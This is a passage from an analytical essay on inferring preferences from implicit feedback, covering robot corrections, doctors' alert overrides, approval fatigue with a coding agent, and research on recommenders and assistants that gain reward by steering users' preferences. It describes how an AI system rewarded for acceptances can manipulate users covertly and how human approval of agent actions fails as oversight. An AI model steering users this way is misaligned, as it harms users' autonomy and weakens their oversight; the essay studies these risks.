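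A model given seven features of the arm's motion predicted these interventions better than one given only the efficiency of the arm's path, which stood in for the standard formula. The researchers conclude that people respond to the history of the motion as well as its current state. However, both models received the whole sequence, so the comparison mainly shows that people react to more than efficiency. The study also doesn't confirm that stalled progress triggers interventions. Predictions mostly improved when the researchers removed the distance to the goal from the features, although distance isn't the same as a recent lack of progress.

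Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished before correcting it, so a system that treated every moment before a correction as approval would sometimes have been wrong. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues had found that the same participants intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent, so an early override does not always mean the system is worse.

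Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned corrections into pairwise preferences of the kind used to train reward models. For each correction, they ranked the corrected motion above the motion the robot had planned. They also assumed that the person became steadily less satisfied before intervening, so they ranked each moment before the intervention above the next one. The study used 876 corrections from the same 120 people, so it isn't independent evidence.

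Suppose the manager lets an assistant fix her spelling, then lets it shorten her sentences, and stops it when it starts changing her conclusions. The method would infer that she liked the spelling fixes most and the changed conclusions least, although she overrode it only once.

Pairs from after the intervention were particularly good for working out where the person wanted the shape to go. Pairs from before it were better for predicting when she would step in. In the tuning runs, their average error was about 0.9 seconds, against 1.1 seconds for the best pairs from after it. Shuffling the order of the learned values made the predictions worse for five of the six models tested, which suggests that the build-up to an override contains information that the override alone does not. The preference-based models did about as well on new people in nearly every comparison.

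Assuming a steady decline is risky for a text assistant, though, because if one sudden blunder prompted the override, the method would also mark down the harmless edits just before it. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet tested whether a robot trained on these preferences needs fewer corrections.

### Doctors who override warnings

Hospitals have much longer records of overrides. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors can override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Expert reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For warnings about drug combinations, the share judged appropriate ranged from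 0% to 95%.

Doctors' common reasons for overriding a drug warning were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who plans to monitor the patient may agree with the warning and still override it. If we treated every override as disagreement, we would count this one as evidence against the warning.

Some overrides are mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug combinations in primary care and found that providers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode warnings most often, and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The others put patients at risk of problems such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Software that learned from these providers to stop showing the warnings would have removed the necessary ones too.

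Doctors can also respond very differently to the same warning depending on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients with a record of having taken such a drug and, by subtraction, about 4% for everyone else. A system using only the overall rate would infer that doctors were lukewarm about the warning, even though they nearly always followed it for patients with no such record.

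Alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after getting so many, distorts the record further. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per appointment, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are associations across clinicians, who may differ in other ways. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that the number and repetition of reminders mattered more than familiarity.

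If a useful reminder usually appears alongside four useless ones, clinicians will often dismiss it, and a model that scores each reminder separately will learn that it is useless too. Timing has a similar effect. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, participants reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for something else.

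Ancker and colleagues found an acceptance rate below 1% for drug warnings, which is too low to distinguish good warnings from bad ones.

### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

People can come to approve requests as automatically as they dismiss them. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before running each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. A high approval rate is expected because most commands are harmless, but it could also mean that people click without reading.

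Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that people stop paying attention to such requests, but he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

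A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the testers' clicks would imply that they preferred running the dangerous command, by a score gap of about 1.8. A developer who knows the catch rate can do better with Bayes' rule. With the figures from the earlier example, if a user catches 13.6% of bad actions, her approval lowers the chance that an action is bad only from 10% to 9.2%. If she caught 5%, she would reject good and bad actions equally often, so her decisions would carry no information about whether an action is bad.

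Many users have stopped producing this signal. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. When an action goes through in such a session, the user has usually made no decision about it.

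Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. A developer who treated interruptions as complaints would instead conclude that experienced users were less satisfied.

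Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which resembles the stalled progress in the robot study. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. So at least 19% of interruptions implied no fault in the agent's work. If every interruption lowered the agent's reward, training would penalise it for giving users enough help to finish the job themselves.

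## Why learning from behaviour can reward steering it

The mistakes described so far come from misreading behaviour. Another problem is that the drafts an assistant shows today affect what the user clicks tomorrow, even if the assistant reads every click correctly.

An assistant that learns from behaviour is rewarded according to what the user does, such as accepting a draft. Its drafts affect what she does, partly through how well they suit her, but also by changing what she is used to and how carefully she checks. The assistant can therefore get more reward either by serving her better or by changing her so that she accepts more. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, similarly describe a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they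 become easier to predict.

### A two-round example

Suppose the project manager's assistant can write in two styles. The manager accepts style A with probability 0.5 the first time she sees it and 0.8 after that. She accepts style B with probability 0.6 every time.

| Styles shown | First round | Second round | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A, then A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
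| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A system that maximises the next acceptance shows B, but one that maximises acceptances over both rounds shows A twice, even though the user began by preferring B. The advantage of showing A grows with more rounds. Over ten rounds, it gets 7.7 acceptances, compared with 6.0 for showing B.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for a simple model in which a user can change once and never change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

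Whether this is bad depends on facts that the numbers don't include. Style A might put the conclusions first, which the manager finds abrupt until she notices that her director now reads her summaries. Or it might leave out the warnings about doubtful figures, so that after one draft she stops checking the figures. Both stories fit 0.5 and 0.8, and an assistant rewarded for acceptances would learn style A in either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues noticed that objectionable influence in their own examples can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

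More detailed logs would not easily show why a user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A model of the system therefore has to include users' opinions, which the log doesn't contain. It also has to allow for recommendations changing those opinions and, as a result, later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender exploits this effect to get more clicks later, as one did in their simulation by polarising users early on.

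### Planning ahead, or not

The two-round example shows that an incentive exists, but not that any assistant acts on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. A system that gets credit only for the next click cannot learn that showing A now leads to more clicks later, so short-sighted training looks like a simple safeguard.

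The safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of the assistant, each only on the next acceptance, and every month keeps the version with the most acceptances overall. A version that happens to favour style A will win, so the monthly selection rewards a long-term strategy even though the training did not. Krueger and colleagues found this effect in small simulations. Moving the systems between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, removed the effect in their simplest tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

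Short-sighted training also doesn't stop a system from exploiting weaknesses that users already have. A misleading headline gets clicks immediately, and a manager may accept a draft today because it opens confidently, without the draft changing the manager. Planning further ahead can help here, because people who feel cheated click less later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive for unwanted influence.

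### When impulse makes the choice

Behaviour can mislead a system about what users want even if the system doesn't change them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps and the host kindly refills it, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

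In their model, a user looks at a series of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next one before she considers leaving. Otherwise she decides on reflection. There is also a probability q after each item that she still wants more on reflection. Items she wants are worth v each, and every item costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her but still cost W. On average,

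session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here 1/(1 − q) is the number of items she wants and p/(1 − p) is the number that impulse adds. She stays away if the utility would be negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Wants more (q) | Impulse continues (p) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
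| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform can't tell from a session of eight items whether the user got a utility of 2 or 8. If it can vary only how strongly its content appeals to impulse, sessions get longer as that appeal increases, until her utility reaches zero. Any further increase makes her quit altogether, which a company that had seen only rising figures would not expect.

The platform in this model wants to make its users happy, not to earn advertising revenue. It goes wrong because it measures their happiness by session length. This measure works if impulse plays no part and each item is worth as much as before. It fails when a change lengthens sessions by appealing to impulse, unless the content also becomes valuable enough to make up for the wasted time.

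For an email assistant, the nearest equivalent is a manager who quickly clicks "accept" on a draft and then spends twenty minutes rewriting it, though her edits at least show the developer some of that extra work. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a person's considered wants are her real ones, which is plausible for crisps but is still a judgement someone has to make.

### When influence is manipulation

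Philosophers disagree about when influence becomes manipulation, and on some definitions telling people about it is enough to end it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes options, but a manipulated person doesn't know what is influencing them. People who know about an influence can take it into account. By this standard, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, while putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though it may still be justified. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

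On this view, disclosure can end manipulation only if it reveals the influence. The dashboard Lai and colleagues proposed would not reveal that the assistant showed the manager style A because people who have seen it once accept it more often.

Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In his example, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that people whose manipulation is visible have usually tried to hide their tactics and failed, but that is hard to believe of this father. Klenk adds that if seeing through manipulation ended it, victims would seem to be at fault for not looking harder, and governments would be tempted to educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators.

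His alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) extends this to automated systems by asking what a method of influence is for, so manipulation doesn't require anyone to intend it. Some web tools test several page designs and automatically install the one that sells most. If that design makes it hard to cancel, the site's owner has acted manipulatively without choosing to.

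An assistant trained only on acceptances fits this description well. It would still fit if the developer told the manager everything, because the explanation would not change how the assistant chose its drafts. However, the definition may be too broad. Klenk acknowledges that it might make all generative AI manipulative, and suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In the story about the director, such a system would presumably have told the manager that the director prefers conclusions first.

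Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer four questions instead of one definition:

- Incentive: would influencing the person raise the system's reward in training?
- Intent: does the system behave as if it were planning for that influence, for example by adapting when circumstances change?
- Covertness: how unaware is the person of the attempt?
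- Harm: would the person have been better off without it?

The two-round example concerns only incentive. An assistant might never discover the benefit of style A, and one with random settings could manipulate someone by accident, without any incentive. Judging harm is difficult because it requires guessing how the person would have changed anyway.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. The researchers call a known influence persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't. The daughter's case doesn't fit either description well, because she didn't agree and nobody took away her choice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, which seems to fit such cases better.

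Under any of these definitions, disclosure makes steering less covert but doesn't change what is rewarded. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still expect greater openness to help, because people can then make better decisions about whether and how to use a system. Disclosure might also reduce how much reward steering earns. If a warning made the manager more careful, so that she accepted style A in the second round less than 70% of the time, showing B twice would earn more. But the developer would still be rewarding acceptances, so training would favour whatever styles still worked on people who had been warned.

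### Whose preferences count

An assistant that tries to do what its user wants faces a further difficulty if those wants change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. To respect her earlier wish, the assistant must overrule her current one. If the developer had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than keeping her on a diet. She would end up satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

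In the two-round example, the answer depends on when we ask the manager. If we measure how much she values a style by her probability of accepting it, the totals are as follows.

| Whose judgement counts | A twice | B twice |
|---|---|---|
| The manager at the start | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The manager at each round | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| The manager at the end | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Judging a system by the preferences users end up with gives it the most freedom to influence them, because it can change their preferences so that they approve of what it did. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this, since people judge a reply after it has affected them. Recommenders that earn a reward for each click resemble the middle row.

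Judging by the user's initial preferences can trap people, though it seems safer. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences while he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging them. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

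Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in each. One of their own proposals allows a system to act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This protects every version, but in several of their examples the only policy that meets the condition is to do nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

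Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking people about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Earlier proposals penalised recommenders for shifting people's tastes in unnatural ways, but Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome such a shift. People also care about how their preferences change, and may be happy to learn a new taste but not to have one pressed on them.

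They suggest that a recommender could warn users before showing something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users what it thinks they prefer. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and the user says that is wrong, it can treat the evenings spent watching them as an anomaly. Unlike Lai and colleagues' dashboard, this would let the user correct the profile. It could also help distinguish between the two stories about style A, since the manager might be glad to get used to putting conclusions first but not to leaving figures unchecked.

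Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could change the meta-preferences too. They expect these to be more stable than everyday preferences, but they don't know how easily a recommender could shift them. If the developer rewarded the assistant whenever users confirmed their profiles, the incentive argument would apply to confirmations just as it does to clicks. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, but point out that some answers would directly conflict with platforms' interests.

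### Advice changes people too

One could reply that all useful advice changes people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that software that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what the student believes. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning, which makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

The reply succeeds against researchers who would classify all intentional influence as manipulation, and against any design that tries to keep users exactly as they are. But it doesn't answer the incentive argument, which doesn't depend on change being bad. That argument is that an assistant rewarded for acceptances gets the same reward for changing a user whether she would welcome the change or resent it.

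The maths software's developer can avoid this by rewarding the software for results on a test that students take without its help. A trick that only made students keener to press "next" would then earn no reward. The manager's acceptances provide no such check on the email assistant. Its developer could add one, for example by counting the errors that her colleagues find in emails she has sent, but would have to collect that information separately from her clicks.

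## Experiments on whether actions predict preferences better than words

A developer who distrusts clicks could ask users what they want, but Lai and colleagues argue that the answers would mislead an assistant more than behaviour does. Their email study is the main evidence for the proposal to learn from implicit feedback. Later experiments with chatbot answers and films suggest that what people say can predict their preferences very well, depending on what they are asked.

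### The email study

Lai and colleagues recruited 50 people who regularly handle email at work and asked them to play a project manager at a large technology company. GPT-5 wrote 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four factors: whether the email is urgent, whether replying takes much effort, whether the sender is important, and whether the request is routine or new. In one scenario, the manager's director wants the full quarterly portfolio summary for a review next week. In another, an analyst needs yesterday's slides again for a call that starts in a few minutes.

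Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios. For each pair, they chose which email they would rather have an AI draft and gave a reason. Participants made 750 choices in all. At the end they ranked the four factors by importance.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices, which gave each scenario a score, and correlated the scores with the factors. The correlation was 0.597 for effort, 0.244 for an important sender, 0.244 for a routine request and about zero for urgency. Only the correlation for effort was statistically significant. Yet participants ranked urgency highest on average, with a mean rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18.

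To estimate how much a developer would lose from this mismatch, the researchers compared three simple rules for predicting the choices. Each rule weights the factors differently and picks the email with the higher total.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
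| Behavioural | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

So a developer who believed the rankings would have done slightly worse than one who ignored them.

Lai and colleagues offer two explanations. One is social desirability, since wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. The other is the availability heuristic, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Urgent emails are stressful, so people remember them. In support, the researchers point out that participants mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave on the spot, but in 66% of their reflections at the end.

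The mismatch was largest among people who said they were uncomfortable with AI. The correlation between a person's stated ranking and the ranking their choices implied was 0.09 for people comfortable with AI and −0.55 for those who were not. Everyone in the uncomfortable group ranked urgency first, and their mean rank for effort was 3.25, close to last. How often people used AI and how much email they handled made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people who are comfortable with AI feel less need to justify wanting its help.

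### Weighing the email result

The behavioural rule had an unfair advantage because its weights came from the same 750 choices it was then tested on. The weights are the three positive correlations, rescaled to add up to 100% (for example, 0.597 divided by their sum of 1.085 is 55%). A rule with so few weights can't gain much from this, but the gap is also small, at 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of the 750 choices. Lai and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, although each person made 15 of them.

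In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the researchers trained four machine-learning models on some of the choices and tested them on the rest. With the four factors as inputs, the models averaged 59.7%, two points better than the stated-preference rule and less than one point better than equal weights. The weakest model, logistic regression, got 58.0%.

The comparison was unfair to the stated-preference rule. Urgency and effort nearly tied in the rankings, but the rule gave them weights of 40% and 30%, as if everyone had ranked urgency first and effort second. If each person's first choice had received 40%, their second 30% and so on, the averages over all 50 people would have been 29% for urgency and 28% for effort. Those weights are much closer to those of the equal-weights rule, which predicted 58.9%.

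The order of the two factors also depends on very few people. The paper doesn't give the size of the uncomfortable group, but the group's mean rank of exactly 3.25 is possible only if its size is a multiple of four, and the other reported averages rule out twelve or more, so it had four or eight members. If it had four, the other 46 participants ranked effort first on average, at 2.09 against 2.15 for urgency. If it had eight, the others favoured effort by more. What Lai and colleagues call a "complete preference inversion" is therefore based on at most eight people, as is their suggestion that people uneasy with AI would benefit most from seeing their revealed preferences.

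The wording of the survey may also have contributed. Participants had chosen emails for an AI to draft, but the ranking question asked what makes "an email worth drafting". An urgent request from a director needs a reply whether a person or an AI drafts it. The form also listed urgency, effort, sender and type in the same order as the stated weights, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling them. Participants who typed 1, 2, 3, 4 to finish quickly would therefore have appeared to misunderstand their own choices.

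Even people who understood themselves perfectly could have produced the same result. Suppose half of the participants want drafts for urgent emails because drafts save time, and the other half don't because they have no time to check the drafts for mistakes. All of them could truthfully rank urgency first, but their choices would cancel out in the pooled scores, so urgency would seem not to matter. The comparison of each person's ranking with their own choices avoids this problem, but 15 choices are too few to measure four factors reliably.

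The scenarios may have hidden an effect of urgency. Each combination of factors had only one scenario, so incidental details could affect that combination's score. The four urgent, low-effort emails ask for a yes or no, a quick confirmation, a file and an updated slide, none of which needs much writing. Two of the four low-effort emails without a deadline ask for a paragraph or a short summary, which an AI could usefully draft. Also, with only 16 scenarios, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

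The finding that people want drafting help with emails that take more effort is more reliable, though unsurprising. The effect is also weaker than some of the reported figures suggest. The paper gives high-effort emails 13.68 times the odds of selection. If that figure described individual choices, a rule based on effort alone would have predicted about 73% of them, so it presumably describes where scenarios fell in the overall ranking. If effort were the only factor that mattered, the 61.3% accuracy would mean that people chose the harder email in about 71% of the pairs where effort differed.

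People's own explanations also fit their choices better than the headline implies. Urgency was the most common theme in the reasons they gave for each choice, but only because the researchers divided effort among several themes. Participants mentioned a complex task in 14.7% of the reasons and a task too simple to need AI in another 12.8%. Together these outnumber the 20.3% that mentioned urgency, even without the 11.2% about saving time. Urgency's jump to 66% in the final reflections is also misleading, because people gave an average of 2.8 themes each at the end, compared with one for each choice, so every theme had more chances to appear. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to about 23%.

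The choices that the researchers call behaviour were also hypothetical. Participants said which of two emails they would prefer help with, but none received a draft to accept, hesitate over or override. The study therefore compares two ways of asking people what they want, and questions about pairs of specific emails did slightly better than a list of abstract factors.

### Mouse and eye movements

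Chang and colleagues recorded people using AI models. Their 59 paid workers picked topics that they had probably heard of but didn't know well, asked at least three questions about each, and spent at least 90 seconds on the answers. In 695 comparisons, answers from two models appeared side by side and the worker said which was better. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position, the webcam's estimate of where the worker was looking, and which character of the answer was at that spot.

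The researchers used these records to calculate how far into each answer the worker had read, how long they had spent on it, and where in the text they were during each twentieth of the session. Other features compared the two answers, such as the difference in reading time. Many features had a second version that left out periods when the worker was probably typing the next question or rating the answers. The researchers then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, to predict the worker's preference. Spending longer on an answer and reading further into it both suggested that the worker liked it.

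The rise in accuracy from 55% to 64% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 60.7%. The baseline was also low because all four models write competent answers and the workers knew too little about the topics to spot subtle errors, so the text alone gave little indication of which answer they would prefer. A text-based reward model would do better where one answer was plainly bad.

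How much the mouse and gaze data each helped depended on the length of the answer. People can read a short answer without touching the mouse, so the pointer's position was only weakly related to where they were looking, and the random forest relied more on gaze. To read a long answer, they had to move the pointer into the text box and scroll, and the pointer then followed their gaze closely. Overall, the mouse data mattered more, since accuracy fell to 60.9% without it and to 62.7% without the gaze data.

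The researchers also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the models' answers from one to ten. Training on predictions from mouse and text features raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Adding gaze data produced the most accurate predictions but reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the training picked up noise from the webcam-based gaze estimates.

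Surprisingly, training on the workers' own judgements raised the score by only 0.11. The smaller gain may partly reflect a difference in training methods rather than an advantage of behaviour over words. The random forest gave a confidence for each prediction, and the training gave more weight to confident ones, but a worker's click on "left" or "right" came with no measure of confidence. More importantly, the random forest had learned what the mouse movements meant from those same judgements. Without them, the researchers could not have known whether a long pause over a paragraph meant interest or confusion.

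Mouse movement raises a privacy concern because it is both the most useful signal and the easiest to collect without users noticing. Eye tracking requires a webcam, the user's permission and a calibration exercise, but any web page can record mouse movements. For long answers, these reveal much of what eye tracking would. A 90-second visit produces about 900 recorded positions, which could show which sentence about a symptom someone stopped at, or how much of an answer about divorce they read. A thumbs-up reveals only what a user chooses to tell the company. In this study, the researchers stored no video and removed the workers' identifiers before releasing the data.

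### Predicting one's own ratings

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether people can predict what they will like, which neither of these experiments did. It used records from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender at the University of Minnesota. For more than a year, the site's home page showed members a film, and those who said they hadn't seen it could guess how many stars they would give it. The researchers found 551 guesses, by 277 members, where the member went on to rate the film at least a day later.

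They compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. These models use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from patterns in many people's ratings. Matrix factorization describes every member and film with a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. An item-neighbourhood model predicts a rating from the member's ratings of similar films. A combined model used all of these predictions and facts such as a film's age and genre.

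| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The guesses were clearly better by correlation and error. The last column shows how well each method predicted which of two films a member would rate higher, which matters most for a recommender. On this measure, the members clearly beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained models could be due to chance, because only 77 members had rated two films differently.

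Chen and colleagues explain the result by splitting a rating into four parts:

rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generously this member rates films, τ is how well this film suits her, and ε covers everything particular to the occasion, such as her mood that evening. Nobody can predict ε. With enough ratings, a recommender can estimate q and μ well, but it learns about τ only from the tastes her ratings have already shown. She may know more about τ, for example that the trailer didn't interest her, or that she loves the director's earlier films but never rated them.

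If this is right, her guess should still be informative after subtracting what the film's and her own average ratings predict. What remained of her guess did correlate with what remained of her rating, at 0.63, compared with at most 0.47 for the models. Adding the guesses to the information the models already used reduced the mean squared error on new data by 26%. A member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace her guess about the film in question, which suggests that she knew something about that film and not only about her general taste.

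The 551 cases are an unusual sample. They make up only 2% of the guesses, and people rate films they chose to watch, which tend to be films they expect to like. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this, and members still predicted their own ratings better than MovieLens did. Most of the films also came from the hundred that MovieLens had ranked highest for the member. Its predictions for these were all similar, which makes a low correlation more likely. For the 60 films from a broader selection, MovieLens's correlation was higher, at 0.54, but the members' was 0.84.

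A guess might also influence the later rating, if someone who predicted four stars wants to be consistent. To check this, Chen and colleagues used 238 films that members had rated earlier and then reported not having seen, so the guess couldn't have influenced the rating. The correlation between the two was 0.67, although some memory of the film may have helped the guess. On these films, which were mostly old and had many ratings, the models did at least as well as the members.

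Earlier research gave good reasons to expect the models to make better predictions. In a 2009 experiment that the paper cites, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's report than from information about the event, though they believed the opposite. Other studies found that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. Recommenders have also predicted which jokes someone will find funny better than the person's friends and relatives did. But a MovieLens member knows her own reaction to a trailer, which her friends don't, and she can also see other people's opinions.

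The recommenders learned from ratings, which are explicit feedback, and the outcome was also a rating, so the study doesn't compare behaviour with words. It does show that a person's statement about a specific item can contain information that a long record of their past feedback lacks. The drawback is that members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only about one in seven of those who saw a prompt ever gave a guess.

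### Written descriptions of taste

Describing someone's taste once might take less effort than making hundreds of separate guesses about it. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared collaborative filtering with predictions from free-form text profiles of users' preferences. The text-based predictions were much better for users with little history and remained competitive as their histories grew. When a language model turned the profiles into a small table of readable features, the table kept much of the useful information. The best predictions came from combining the text, the table and the interaction history.

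This goes further than earlier work, in which text mainly helped with new users. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) collected people's ratings and their own descriptions of what they liked. Given only the descriptions and few or no examples, language models recommended items about as well as collaborative filtering did from a few ratings. *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (2024) instead had a language model write the profiles from people's ratings. These also worked well for new users, but didn't improve with more data as matrix factorization did. Because these profiles summarize past ratings, they don't test whether people can describe their own preferences.

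In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tried self-description on a different problem, assigning people to roles. Participants described in their own words what they would like to do, and a language model converted the descriptions into a number for each role. The participants preferred the resulting matches. They could easily write a paragraph about their tastes, but stating a precise value for every role would have been tedious.

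Studies of product reviews are less encouraging. In *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?*, da Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question how much review text adds to strong collaborative filtering. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that removing or distorting reviews did not necessarily make recommendations less accurate. But a review is about one product, and its star rating may already contain most of what the text reveals about the reviewer's taste. A general statement of taste, such as "I like slow thrillers and can't stand voice-overs", gives a recommender information it can use even for films that nobody has rated.

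### Reasons and tastes

All of this can be true if people often misreport why they chose something but are good at knowing and describing what they like. The project manager would have to think back over many emails and separate urgency from everything that usually comes with it before she could tell a settings page that urgency is what makes her want a draft. If her hardest emails also tend to be her most urgent, she may never have been able to notice which of the two matters, whereas Lai and colleagues deliberately separated them. But she only has to imagine having a draft of this quarter's summary to say whether she would like one.

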